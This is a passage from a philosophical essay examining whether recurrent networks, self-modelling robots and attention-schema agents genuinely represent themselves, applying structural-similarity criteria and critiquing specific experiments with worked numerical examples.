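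The first half of the dilemma seems right, but the second is less convincing. Detectors and clear representations may both have a structural match, but the match can still matter in the clear cases, just as oxygen is part of why things burn even though it is also present in rooms that aren't on fire. Offline activity without a match doesn't seem to be representation. The robot's search began offline, but the noise that started it was unrelated to the target's location, and calling that noise a representation of the target would explain nothing. A rat's rehearsal of a route helps only if the sequence of cells corresponds to a path the rat could take. Artiga accepts that offline reasoning probably needs some structural match. So similarity may well be part, though not all, of the job that a representation does.

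### One map or many states

Facchin later withdrew the claim that detectors meet Gładziejewski's conditions. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, argues that philosophers have used the term "structural representation" for four different things:

| Notion | What matches the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural map | The arrangement of parts within one vehicle | A map of Europe |
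| Structural simulation | The steps from one computational state to another | A program that subtracts each sale from a record of a shop's stock |
| Structural space | The range of states that a graded detector can be in | The possible heights of the mercury in a thermometer |
| Structural dynamics | The sequence of states that a detector goes through | A garage door sensor registering cars over a day |

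Gładziejewski's conditions describe maps. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees has no parts arranged like anything in the room. A structural match appears only when someone compares its states on different occasions, so a detector's state is not a structural map. The same reasoning rules out the capacitor as a map, since at any moment it holds only a certain amount of charge, but it does not answer Facchin's objection about the firing pin, that a correspondence can cause success without being a representation.

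The distinction matters for neural networks because much of the evidence about them concerns structural spaces. Morgan cites work on networks trained to sort inputs into categories. Each input produces a pattern of activity in the inner layer, these patterns form clusters, and the distances between clusters match how similar the categories are. Patricia and Paul Churchland call this match a literal isomorphism. But the network resembles a thermometer more than a map in that it produces only one of these patterns at a time, and no single pattern contains the arrangement of the clusters.

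The philosopher Oron Shagrir has a stronger example, which Morgan summarises. In a model of how the brain controls eye movements, a recurrent network has a series of stable activity patterns arranged along a line, and its current position on the line tracks where the eyes are pointing. Shagrir uses the example against Ramsey's claim that newer theories of the brain rarely posit structural representations. Facchin classes cases like Shagrir's as structural simulations and thinks Ramsey was right about simple classifiers but wrong to generalise from them.

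For all such networks, Artiga asks for more evidence than a match between relations among the network's states and relations in the world. Researchers also need to show that the network would do its task less well if they weakened this match while each state still corresponded to the same thing. In a network that merely attached the right response to each state, the arrangement of the states could change without affecting performance.

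A network could in principle contain a structural map. Four numbers in one hidden state might give the positions of A, B, C and D, and later layers might answer questions by comparing the differences between them. Swapping two of the numbers should then produce the planner's six errors, and rearranging the actual places to match the swapped numbers should remove the errors. If the network could also use the numbers to plan a journey without any input from the road, it would meet most of Gładziejewski's conditions, though it would still need a way to discover that a position was wrong.

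Philosophers would probably still disagree about such a network. Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* extends an account of simple analogue representations, such as thermometers, to maps, which suggests that maps differ from thermometers mainly in complexity. Someone who agrees can count both as representations, but would then need another reply to Ramsey's argument about the thermostat. Facchin has withdrawn the argument about detectors but still opposes representational theories of the mind. Someone with that view would think it a complete explanation to say that the planner compares four numbers and answers correctly when they fit the road. Ramsey would reply that this leaves out why comparing those numbers is a good way to answer questions about a road.

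## Applying structural similarity to a state that represents itself

The argument that structural similarity causes success depends on being able to change the vehicle and the target independently, as an experimenter can with a map and a road. In same-state self-representation, one state is both vehicle and target, so changing either changes the other.

Theories that explain representation by resemblance have long faced the problem that everything resembles itself. A road map resembles itself more closely than it resembles any road, yet it isn't a map of itself. Facchin, who cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman for this problem, thinks Gładziejewski's condition about guiding action solves it, because travellers use a map to decide what to do about roads, not about the map itself.

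This works for maps because travellers rarely need to do anything to them, but a recurrent network acts on its own hidden state at every step, when it turns that state into the next one. The mention of action is therefore not enough to keep every hidden state from counting as a representation of itself. Facchin does not check all four conditions with one state in both roles. Doing so extends the account to a case it was not designed for, and Gładziejewski might dispute some of the steps, but the result seems clear.

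### One state in both roles

The condition of similarity is bound to hold. If one pairs each part of the state with itself, then for any relation V among the parts,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if V(vᵢ, vⱼ)

This is true of every state of every object. The match is perfect, and it stays perfect whatever anyone does to the parts.

If the map in the planning program were the road itself, swapping two marks would also swap two places, so the program would still answer all 12 questions correctly instead of 6.

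No intervention can make a state match itself better or worse, so this similarity can't be causally relevant to success. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also hold that changing a vehicle's structure affects success only insofar as it changes the match with the target. On their account, if a state's only job were to represent itself structurally, scrambling it completely would not affect the system's success. So if scrambling a hidden state does harm a network, the state must be useful for some other reason.

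A defender could make a mismatch possible again by defining the target as the same units under a different relation. Suppose that the more active a unit is, the more strongly its outgoing connections affect the network's output. Each unit still corresponds to itself, but the match can now fail because an experimenter can weaken a connection without changing the activations. However, it can fail only because the activations now correspond to the strengths of the connections. The defender is then making a testable claim, but no longer claiming that a state represents itself.

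Decoupling works little better here. A self-representing state cannot be strongly decoupled from what it represents, because a system that uses a state is in causal contact with it. The state counts as weakly decoupled only on the technicality that no state causes itself. But philosophers care about decoupling because they think of representations as standing in for things that may be absent, and a state is never absent while the system is using it.

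The system also cannot detect an error, because on this account a vehicle misrepresents its target when the two do not match, and a state always matches itself.

That leaves the condition about action, which is the only one where something interesting happens. Many networks divide a hidden state h by its own size, so that

h′ = h / ‖h‖

The size of the state determines what the network does to it, so in a sense the state guides an action regarding itself. But the network does not exploit the state's similarity to itself. Similarly, when someone folds a map along its creases, the creases guide what the person does to the map, but nobody would conclude that the map represents its creases. States that guide actions regarding themselves are easy to find in a network, but none can do so through a similarity that might have been absent, because every state is necessarily similar to itself.

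### Kriegel's part that represents the whole

A natural response is to let one part of a state represent the whole, an idea whose most developed version comes from the philosophy of consciousness. In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Kriegel (2007) starts from the idea that a mental state is conscious when the person is aware of it, and that being aware of it involves representing it. Someone who consciously sees a blue sky perceives the sky and represents that perception. On the standard version of this theory, the awareness is a second, separate state, but Kriegel wants it to belong to the conscious state itself.

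The simplest way to achieve this is to say that the perception represents itself. Kriegel sees a serious problem with that, because naturalistic accounts of representation require, very roughly, a causal relation between a representation and what it represents, and a state can't cause itself. In *Subjective Consciousness*, a review of a later book by Kriegel, Levine puts the difficulty more sharply, saying that on causal accounts either everything represents itself or nothing does.

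Kriegel therefore divides the conscious state into two parts, a perception and an awareness that represents the perception. One part can cause the other, much as an egg is hard because it was boiled. As Kriegel admits, this account so far differs from the standard theory only in counting the two parts as one state.

To make the difference real, Kriegel suggests that the awareness represents the whole state by representing the perception, as a painting can represent a cabinet by showing its front door. Since the awareness is part of the whole, the state would then represent itself, though only indirectly. Kriegel also requires that the two parts form a complex and not just a sum. A molecule is a complex because it ceases to exist if its atoms drift apart, even though the atoms survive. The perception and the awareness form a complex if some psychological process integrates them, as the brain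 combines the colour and sound of a passing car. Kriegel thinks this should be testable, since an integrated whole ought to have effects that a mere pair of states lacks.

Kriegel lists several worries about the cabinet example. It is unclear how indirect representation applies to states rather than to objects like cabinets, and it is unclear what makes a representation of a door also represent the cabinet, rather than only the door. Requiring integration may help with the second worry, because a door and a frame have to fit together in a particular way to work as a cabinet.

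Levine doubts both parts of this answer. When the brain combines "this is red" with "this is square", it forms a single representation of a red square. If the perception and the awareness combined in a similar way, there would no longer be two parts, one representing the other. Otherwise, the perception still represents the sky, the awareness still represents the perception, and it is hard to see why they count as one state, however well the neurons behind them synchronise. As for the cabinet, Levine suggests that someone who sees the front of a house may then think of the whole house, which would involve two representations, neither of them indirect.

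*Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* (2014) attributes to Kriegel the general principle that if X represents Y, and Y is highly integrated into a complex object Z, then X indirectly represents Z. The paper offers counterexamples to this principle and argues that we can explain the cases that seem to support it without assuming indirect representation.

The principle would be very easy to satisfy in neural networks. Suppose one unit represents the activation of another. The parts of a trained network depend on one another throughout, so the second unit is highly integrated into the network, and the first would indirectly represent the whole network. Any second-order representation would then automatically be a system self-model too. Someone could require a tighter form of integration, but they would have to specify which form and explain why it should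 affect what the first unit represents.

### Why error is welcome here

Much of the debate about Kriegel's theory concerns mistakes about one's own experience. Many philosophers find it incredible that someone could be aware of a tickle and have no such experience, or be aware of a tickle when the experience is actually a pain. The standard theory seems to allow both, because a separate higher-order state could be wrong about its target or have no target at all. Weisberg, in *Same old, same old*, concludes that putting the awareness and the perception into one state does not avoid this problem. Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, explains that Kriegel's complex can't exist without both parts, so the awareness always has a perception to be about, but it could still misrepresent some or even all of the perception's qualities.

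This counts against Kriegel's explanation of consciousness, but it helps anyone trying to meet the job description challenge. If the awareness can be wrong about the perception, then an accurate awareness might help the system where an inaccurate one would not. The two projects require opposite things of self-representation, so someone who borrows a theory of consciousness to describe a neural network should check which project the theory suits.

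Giustina's *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism* explains that Kriegel came to hold that self-representation constitutes what an experience is like. On this view, if a taste experience represents itself as representing strawberry, it tastes of strawberry even if it represents banana, so nobody can be wrong about how their experience feels. Giustina objects that such awareness is no cognitive achievement, because it creates the facts about how the experience feels and so can't acquire information about them. Similarly, a network would have no use for a representation of its own state that counted as correct whatever its content.

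On Kriegel's earlier proposal, the awareness and the perception can change separately, so the match between them could vary and error is possible. But here one part of the state represents another, which is second-order representation. The claim that the whole state represents itself depends entirely on the further step from representing a part to representing the whole, as in the example of the cabinet and its door.

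### A unit that forecasts the activity of its own state

A small invented network illustrates what happens when one part of a hidden state has to take account of the whole state, including itself. The hidden state has four units, A, B, C and F. At each step, the network computes all four activations from the new input and the previous hidden state. F's activation, f, is a forecast of m, the mean activation of all four units.

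A control circuit reads f and sets the gain, a number by which the network multiplies the whole state before passing it on. The network overloads if the mean it passes on is above 0.8. The circuit leaves the gain at 1 when f is 0.8 or less and otherwise sets it to 0.8 / f, which would bring the mean down to 0.8 if the forecast were right.

At one step, F forecasts 0.6, while A, B and C have activations of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. The actual mean is

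m = (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.9

The gain stays at 1, the network passes on a mean of 0.9, and it overloads.

One can explain this by the wiring alone. The input and the previous state produced high activations in the other units but an activation of 0.6 in F, which was too low to make the circuit reduce the gain. Alternatively, one can explain it by a mismatch between F and the state. F represented the state as less active than it was, so the circuit did what would have been appropriate for a less active state.

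It might seem that a forecast of 0.9 would have prevented the overload. But F is one of the four units, so raising its activation to 0.9 also raises the mean, to 0.975. The gain drops to about 0.89, the network passes on a mean of about 0.87, and it still overloads. The forecast is right only if

f = (3.0 + f) / 4

which gives f = 1.0. This is the average of A, B and C. The same holds for any activations of the other units, so F gets the whole state right exactly when it gets the other three right. F's own contribution to its target drops out of the calculation, and what is left is second-order representation, if it is representation at all.

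The table compares two forecasts in two situations. Reducing the gain without need also counts as a failure, because it weakens the signal.

| | A, B and C average 0.6 | A, B and C average 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| F forecasts 0.6 | Gain 1, passes on 0.60: works | Gain 1, passes on 0.90: overloads |
| F forecasts 1.0 | Gain 0.8, passes on 0.56: weakens the signal | Gain 0.8, passes on 0.80: works |

The same forecast helps in one situation and harms in the other, so predicting success also requires knowing whether the forecast agrees with the activity of the other units. The planner's maps showed the same pattern, which can't arise when vehicle and target are identical.

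All four results in the table can be predicted from the wiring. The explanation by mismatch adds that the overload and the weakened signal are both forecasting errors, and it suggests retraining the connections into F without changing the limit or the rule for the gain. A sceptic can recommend the same repair by noting that f and m differ, without claiming that f is about m. A defender can reply that this leaves out why the difference matters to how the circuit works. The circuit never reads A, B or C, and it uses f where it needs a value for the state's activity.

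Facchin's smoke alarm gives the sceptic a better reply. The charge in the alarm's capacitor changes along with fumes that never touch the device. In the invented network, the input and the previous state drive both F and the other units, so F changes along with units that do not act on it during that step. If the capacitor is just a battery that keeps a bell ringing for a suitable time, F may be just a control knob that usually turns by a suitable amount. The network could be given a way to find its own errors, by comparing f with m after each step and using the difference, here 0.3, to correct the next forecast. That would not settle whether F is more than a control knob, because Facchin's alarm has an error check too.

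F is also a weak example of a structural representation, because a single activation, like a thermometer's reading, has no parts whose arrangement could match anything. The example shows how a mismatch inside one state can explain a failure, but a defender would need a more elaborate network to show that structural similarity provides the explanation.

### Earlier states and whole systems

Vehicle and target are easier to separate when a later state represents an earlier one. Suppose a network copies the activations of two units, 0.2 and 0.5, into two spare units. One step later, the original units have activations of 0.3 and 0.5. The network subtracts the copies from these new activations, which gives a rise of 0.1 for the first unit and no change for the second. If an experimenter swaps the copies before the subtraction, the network wrongly computes a fall of 0.2 for the first unit and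 a rise of 0.3 for the second.

The copies can match the earlier activations more or less closely, and the network can be wrong about its own past. By the time it makes the comparison, the earlier state no longer exists, so the copies stand in for something absent. Levine notes that there is no obvious reason why one state couldn't represent another through a causal relation. The copies are still more like a pair of thermometers than a map, unless the network also uses relations between them, for instance to work out which unit used to be more active.

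If this is representation, it is second-order, even when a network settles into a stable pattern and each hidden state has the same activations as the one before. In that case, a later occurrence of the pattern at most represents an earlier one, rather than itself. The two occurrences match only as long as nothing disturbs the network, so the match could be useful.

The target can also be the whole system. A floor plan on a museum wall is part of the museum, and it represents the museum, including that wall. Distances between marks on the plan correspond to distances between rooms. If builders move a door and nobody updates the plan, visitors may get lost. A network component that stored the lengths of a robot's limbs or a chatbot's tendencies could also be accurate or inaccurate, and the system could use it to plan actions. This component would be a system self-model, and it could be a structural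 map like the floor plan.

A part can't match its whole in every detail. If a plan of a museum hung on the museum's wall and showed everything on that wall, it would have to include a picture of itself, which would include a smaller picture, and so on. Three units in a network of twelve can't correspond one to one with all twelve. They can match the network only coarsely, for example with one unit for each group of four. A coarse match need not be a fault, since good maps are selective, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski point out. But anyone who claims that a component represents "the network" should specify which features of the network it matches, and an experimenter should vary those features separately from the component.

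### Self-representation without similarity

A defender of same-state self-representation can reply that structural similarity is only one way to represent something, and that a state might represent itself in another way. For example, the sentence "This sentence is written in English", which Giustina takes from Kriegel's discussion, is about itself, but not because it resembles itself. Such sentences can also be false, as "This sentence has six words" is, so one thing can be both vehicle and target and still misrepresent itself.

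The sentences are about themselves because people read them that way. Kriegel calls their content derivative because it depends on interpretation, and holds that a conscious state must represent itself non-derivatively. A hidden state has no reader inside the network, so anyone who claims that it represents itself has to find something else that makes it about itself.

Kidd proposes an answer modelled on words like "I" and "now". The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, because "I", "here" and "now" refer to the speaker, place and time. Similarly, a self-representation might refer directly to whatever state it occurs in, which would protect it from error in the actual world, though error would remain logically possible. *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, a blog post about Kidd's paper, objects that a theory with two separate states could use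 the same kind of reference, so Kidd's proposal does not favour the view that a state represents itself.

Pointing could be a real job in a network. Suppose that the network with the gain circuit stored two forecasts, one for its current state and one for the next. It might mark each forecast so that the circuit applied it at the right time. If someone swapped the markers, the circuit would adjust the gain at the wrong moments, even though both forecasts were accurate. The marker for "this state" would direct the forecast to the right use, but it would not describe the state. A network that always kept its current forecast in the same unit would not need the marker, since the wiring would already deliver each forecast to the right place.

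A state might instead represent itself by containing itself, as a quotation contains the words it quotes. Giustina thinks such a theory could restore what Kriegel's later theory loses, including the idea that awareness gives someone information about an experience. But she also thinks it would be closer to a theory of acquaintance, on which people are directly aware of their experiences and do not have to represent them. For the job description challenge, moving to a theory of acquaintance amounts to withdrawing the claim that the state represents itself. The blog post adds that quotational views cannot allow for misrepresentation.

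Dretske's appeal to history does not help either. Training could not have favoured one state over another for indicating itself, because every state indicates itself equally well.

The last possibility is a functional account, on which a state represents itself because of the role it plays, for example in reports and plans. Levine thinks such an account might work, but that Kriegel would have to give up the idea that self-awareness is a manifest feature of experience and not just a disposition. Describing a neural network doesn't require giving up that idea, so the account looks more promising there. Suppose a chatbot writes "my activity is high" whenever a hidden state is large. If a circuit produces the sentence directly from the size of the state, the state is a causal mediator, like the firing pin. The case for representation is better if the network first registers the size in a further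 state, which might be wrong and which other processes also use. But then the further state represents the first one, so the claim is about second-order representation.

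## Judging self-models in recurrent networks and robots

Ye holds that a network keeps a representation of its own acting only while the representation helps it predict. That would give the hidden state in Ye's recurrent network a job beyond passing on influence, if the experiments support the claim.

### What agency gain measures

In most of Ye's experiments, the signal has four channels, and the network's action a affects only the first, by adding 2a to its reading. In the control, random noise with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles earlier ones) replaces the action. When Ye disconnected the action for 2,000 steps, the original network recovered to 74.8% of its usual prediction accuracy and the control to only 57.2%. Ye took this as a sign that the original network had implicitly separated the changes it caused from other changes.

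To measure the separation, Ye trained two predictors that read the same hidden state. Only one of them also receives the action. Agency gain is the difference between their squared errors:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

Suppose the action is 0 or 1 with equal probability and everything else about the channel is predictable. The action then adds either 0 or 2. The predictor without the action does best by always adding 1, which gives a squared error of 1. The predictor with the action makes no error, so the agency gain is 1. If the action is always 1, both predictors learn to add 2 and the gain is zero. When Ye trained the network to choose actions that raised agency gain, the action did settle at a nearly constant value, and the gain vanished.

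This calculation doesn't depend on who chose the action. Someone who knows whether a sluice is open will predict the level of a river better than someone who doesn't, whoever opened it. In the first phase of Ye's training, a random generator chose the actions, and the predictor that received them had 98.8% less error than the one that didn't. Once the network chose its own actions, its error was 80.7% lower.

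Ye therefore added another test, which gives the informed predictor a zero in place of the true action and measures how much its error grows. The error stayed about the same in the first phase (0.95 times its usual size) and grew 17-fold after the network had learned to act. But Ye explains that the untrained network's actions were already close to zero, so replacing them with zero made little difference. The two results show that the predictor depends on large actions, but not that anything in the network marks those actions as its own.

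Agency gain also reveals little about the hidden state, because the informed predictor receives the action directly. Ye measured it with the recurrent weights still at their random starting values.

### Does the encoding last because it is useful?

The evidence about the hidden state comes from an experiment that alternated periods of acting with quiet periods. After Ye removed the extra error signal, "currently acting" could be read from the hidden state with 94.9% accuracy in the original network and 53.9% in the control. Ye concludes that the encoding lasted in the original network because it helped prediction and decayed in the control because it did not.

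It is hard to see how the control's encoding could have decayed, because an error signal affects a network only by changing its weights, and Ye reports freezing all of them for the final 5,000 steps. With frozen weights, the same inputs and the same starting state, a network computes the same hidden states whether or not an error is calculated. The control could not unlearn its encoding, so usefulness can't have protected the other network from unlearning.

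Usefulness may not have shaped the encoding earlier either. According to Ye, the recurrent weights learned from the extra error signal, and the design keeps the predictors' errors from reaching the hidden state. If that also held in this experiment, training did not push the weights to preserve information that helped prediction.

The control's accuracy must have fallen for some other reason. A classifier that is still learning is corrected at every step, so if each period of acting or quiet lasts for many steps, it can score well by adjusting towards the latest label without reading much from the hidden state. Freezing the weights would end this, which could explain the drop. The noise could also be responsible, because it can match the actions in mean, variance and autocorrelation without starting and stopping when they do. The control's inputs would then contain little information about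 which period it was in.

In the original network, by contrast, the action shows up in the first channel. This experiment had a two-step delay, so the network had to carry some information forward, but for most of a burst the current reading still reflects what the network has just done. Ye acknowledges that the state stays anchored in the present observation. The state therefore works as a detector, like the firing pin, even though it detects the network's own output.

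A better experiment would let the weights keep learning from prediction errors after the extra signal had gone, and would separate usefulness from visibility. For instance, a marker could light up during each burst on a channel that the network receives but doesn't have to predict. Bursts could also affect the signal only after a long delay, when no trace of them remained in the input. The two explanations would then predict different results:

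| Input shows the bursts | Knowing about bursts helps prediction | Encoding if usefulness preserves it | Encoding if it is a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Lasts | Lasts |
| Yes | No | Fades | Lasts |
| No | Yes | Lasts | Fades |
| No | No | Fades | Fades |

Ye's result for "recently acted" probably belongs in the last row, so it doesn't settle the question. Ye labelled each step as active, as one of the 50 steps after a burst, or as quiet, and trained the hidden state to encode these labels. A probe still recognised only 12.3% of the post-burst steps. Making the actions stronger added 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex probe did even worse. After a burst, the action no longer shows in the input, but it also no longer affects the signal, so remembering it is of little use to the network.

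### What feedback about past actions changed

Ye then gave the network one more input, a running record of the size of its recent actions:

τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t − 1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

With this trace, recall of "recently acted" rose from 12.3% to 56.5%. Ye calls the trace proprioceptive, after people's sense of how their limbs are moving, and concludes that it turned implicit knowledge into an explicit self-representation.

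The trace that the network receives already contains most of the information needed to sort the steps. If a long burst of actions of size 1 brings τ close to 1, τ falls to about 0.60 ten steps after the burst and 0.08 after fifty. Checking whether τ is above 0.08 would therefore sort the steps fairly well. So the simplest rival description is that the hidden state copies a reading from an instrument that Ye attached. If the instrument had recorded another machine's actions, the network could presumably have encoded those just as well.

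"Recently acted" is still a more promising content than "currently acting", because the action is over by then and the state could stand in for something absent. But the network would have to use the record. With the trace, the informed predictor had 80.7% less error than the other predictor, compared with 81.1% less without the trace, so by this measure making past actions readable brought no benefit.

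Ye also paired the steps after a burst with sentences such as "i moved" and quiet steps with "the world changed". A probe told the two apart with 80.1% accuracy, compared with 64.4% in the control. The word "i" may mean only that the trace is high. An experimenter could test whether it means more by giving a quiet network the hidden state that normally follows a burst and checking whether the network behaves as if it had just acted.

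### Robots that plan with a model of their own body

An older line of work has a much better claim to self-models. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body and used the result to plan how to walk. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. It began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 candidate models of the body that might explain the recording, each a simulation of limbs joined in some arrangement. The robot then made the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, and used the new data to improve them.

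After 16 such movements, the best model had the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs. When the robot moved at random instead, this happened in only 7 or 8 runs. The researchers took the most successful model, searched for ways of walking within the simulation, and tried them on the real robot. The robot moved forward fairly consistently, though not exactly as far as predicted, whereas random movements took it in no particular direction.

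They then removed part of a leg. Starting from the old model, the robot made new test movements and estimated the length of the shortened leg with an average error of 2.17 cm. The error was about 5 cm when the movements were random. The robot used a revised model to produce a different gait and could walk forward again.

This case is like the example of the planner and the road in the discussion of structural similarity, with the robot's own body in place of the road. When the leg broke, the body changed but the model didn't, so the model became inaccurate. A plan based on the old model should work on the intact body and do badly on the damaged one, and a plan based on the new model should do the reverse. An experimenter could test this by measuring how far the robot walks with each of the four combinations of model and body. The robot also tries out movements in simulation before making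 them, and it revises the model when its sensor readings are unexpected.

A mechanist could call this fitting numbers to data. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), which applies the method to soft mechanisms, describes self-modelling as "an extension of classical system identification". System identification is the engineer's term for inferring equations for a machine from its inputs and outputs. That describes how the robot obtains its model, which could still serve as a stand-in for the body.

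Control adaptation, which the same paper contrasts with self-modelling, is a more serious rival explanation. A robot that uses it finds movements that work after damage without first modelling its body. Either kind of robot might limp forward again, so recovery alone does not reveal a self-model. The difference should appear when the task changes. A robot with an accurate model of its damaged body can plan how to turn or step over a ledge without further trials, while a robot that has only found a new way to walk forward would probably have to experiment again. Describing the first robot as having a model of its body is justified because it lets us predict this difference.

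More recent robots use other data for their models. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) identifies missing or failed limbs by comparing readings from the robot's motion sensors, its only source of data, with simulations of possible damage. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) studied robots that learn their shape from camera images. Adding blur and noise to the images made the robots worse at predicting their shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images restored nearly normal performance. This is roughly what we would expect if success depends on how well the model matches the body, although bad images could also harm other parts of the system.

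None of this explains what makes the model a model of the robot itself. The 2006 program would have modelled another robot just as readily if someone had connected it to that robot's motors and sensors. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that partly addresses this problem. The robot identifies its own body among several in view by finding the one that moves in response to its commands, then builds a three-dimensional model of that body for reaching and for planning around obstacles. If a second robot copied its movements exactly, the humanoid might pick the wrong body. The content of its judgement is therefore something like "this is the body my commands move". That is a modest sense of "my", but the judgement can be wrong, and a mistake would spoil the plans that depend on it.

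### A stable core that may not be a self

Lipson's laboratory has since looked for a self that emerges in training without being designed. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and bob up and down, one at a time in a repeating cycle. They grouped the neurons in each layer of its network by how similarly they responded and called the largest group the "self". This group scored 16.9 percentage points higher than the rest on a measure of how well neurons kept their activity and their relations to other neurons when the behaviour changed. The difference was much weaker in robots that learned only to walk.

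The "self" neurons also mattered to performance. When the robot had to learn a new behaviour, freezing the weights into these neurons did less harm than freezing the weights into the same number of other neurons, but scrambling them did more harm than scrambling the others.

The obvious rival explanation is a shared backbone, a set of neurons that compute things every behaviour needs. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reply that a generic backbone would be stable but would not help organise one body's actions across behaviours. That doesn't seem right, because any backbone that all three behaviours need will help organise all three.

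They also argue that the agent is the only thing common to every task, but in the main experiments the flat ground, friction and gravity stayed the same too. The stable neurons might carry information about any of these, or about several at once. An experimenter could change gravity while keeping the body the same, then lengthen the legs while keeping gravity the same. If the group reorganised only after the second change, that would be some evidence that it concerns the body. Even so, stability doesn't specify what the neurons represent. Calling them a "self-representation" would add something only once someone said what they represent about the body and how they could misrepresent it.

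### Agents with a model of their own attention

The psychologist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, tested this on a network that played a game of catch. A ball fell through a 10 × 10 pixel grid toward a paddle at the bottom. At each step, random noise turned half of the pixels black, except inside a 3 × 3 pixel spotlight that the agent could move. The agent gained half a point at each step if the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point otherwise, so a perfect game of ten steps earned 5 points for tracking.

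The agent's attention schema was a second grid that showed where the spotlight was. Agents trained with this grid learned to score about 3.5, but did much worse when the researchers switched it off. Agents trained without it reached only about 0.4.

If the display represents anything, it represents another part of the agent's processing, which makes it a second-order representation. The display could instead be described as just a helpful extra input. Wilterson and Graziano reply that it adds no new information, because the spotlight is already visible as a clean patch in the noise.

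That is less clear than it sounds. At any moment there are 63 other places where a 3 × 3 patch could be. If half of the pixels are black at random, the probability that a patch has at most one black pixel is

(1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 10 / 512

or about 2%. So on average, at least one other patch looks as clean as a spotlight with the ball in it. The agent could use earlier frames to resolve the doubt, but that is a hard thing for a small network to learn. The display spares it the effort, as a speedometer spares a driver from judging speed by the passing trees. And because the researchers copied the spotlight's position into the display, the display could never be wrong.

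Switching the display off removes both its information and its match to the spotlight, so shifting the display would be more informative. Suppose the ball and the centre of the spotlight are both in column 6, but the display shows the spotlight in column 4. If the agent steers by the display, it should move the spotlight two columns to the right and lose the ball. This predictable error would show that the agent relies on the display matching the spotlight's position.

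In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent could learn such a schema instead of receiving one. They replaced the display with a square that the agent could move freely, independently of the spotlight. Their agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking. When they made the square move at random, the score fell to 0.93, and an agent trained without a square scored −0.39.

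The square carried some information about the spotlight's position but did not copy it. A separate network located the spotlight 60% of the time from the noisy image alone, and 81% of the time when it also received the square. An agent with a hard-wired display scored no better than one that had learned to use the square.

Here the agent acts to keep the square informative, and it performs worse when the square is not. But the square could represent either where the agent's attention is or where the ball is. A tracking score of 3.74 means that the spotlight contained the ball on about 97% of steps, so a square that carries information about the spotlight also carries information about the ball. To separate the two, one could push the spotlight off the ball during a game and see which one the square follows.

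Piefke and colleagues also varied the noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious and randomising the square did little harm. But the square carried more information about the spotlight than a randomly moving square would. This counts against a general version of Ye's claim, since a state can evidently carry information about the system when the system hardly needs that information.

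Later work has put attention schemas into transformers. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that an agent with a schema was better at judging other agents' attention, and that its own attention was easier for them to judge. The gains were specific to such tasks, so they did not come merely from added complexity. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) added a module that compresses and controls a transformer's attention, and reports better performance on several kinds of data. Such a module may help by making attention more orderly, even if nothing in the network uses the compressed version as a description of its attention.

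### Networks that learn to predict their own activations

The same worry is stronger when the training task itself is self-prediction. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. They gave each network extra outputs, which had to predict the activations a in one or more of its own inner layers. With â for the prediction, n for the number of activations and L for the error in classification, training reduced

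w₁L + (w₂ / n)(â − a)²

where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the two tasks. The networks that predicted themselves became simpler. The weights in their final layer clustered more closely around zero, and a more theoretical measure of complexity also fell. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or dropped slightly, with a small improvement on film reviews.

Regularization, meaning any pressure in training that favours simpler solutions, explains this well. A network can shrink the error (â − a)² by improving its prediction â or by making the activation a easier to predict. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for half of the images and 4 for the rest, and the network always predicts 3, giving a squared error of 1. If the weights change so that the activations are 2.9 and 3.1, the same constant prediction has an error of only 0.01. The error has fallen because the activation varies less, without the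 network learning anything about itself. Later weights can make up for the smaller difference by amplifying it.

Premakumar and colleagues describe the effect as self-regularization, though they attribute it to self-modelling. They removed the outputs that made the predictions before measuring complexity, so the simplicity they found was a lasting effect of training rather than the work of a self-model in use. In the networks that classified digits, the layer that made the predictions received the same activations it had to predict, so it could have solved the task perfectly by copying them. Such a copy would have little to stand in for, because the original activations were still present.

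A forecast of future activations can't be a simple copy. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built small agents that had to find food and avoid predators. Their added modules forecast the agents' hidden states five steps ahead, estimated their confidence and signalled when a prediction failed. The forecasts improved with training, but the agents didn't get better at the task. They ate 0.75 items of food per death, compared with 0.74 for agents without the modules, 0.85 for agents whose modules had random targets and 0.86 for a plain network of similar size. None of these differences was statistically significant.

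The agents had learned to ignore the modules. The confidence estimate hardly varied, and when Xie overrode it, the agents' choices barely changed. A probe might well have found information about the agents' own future in the modules, but that information would not meet the job description challenge because the agents did not use it.

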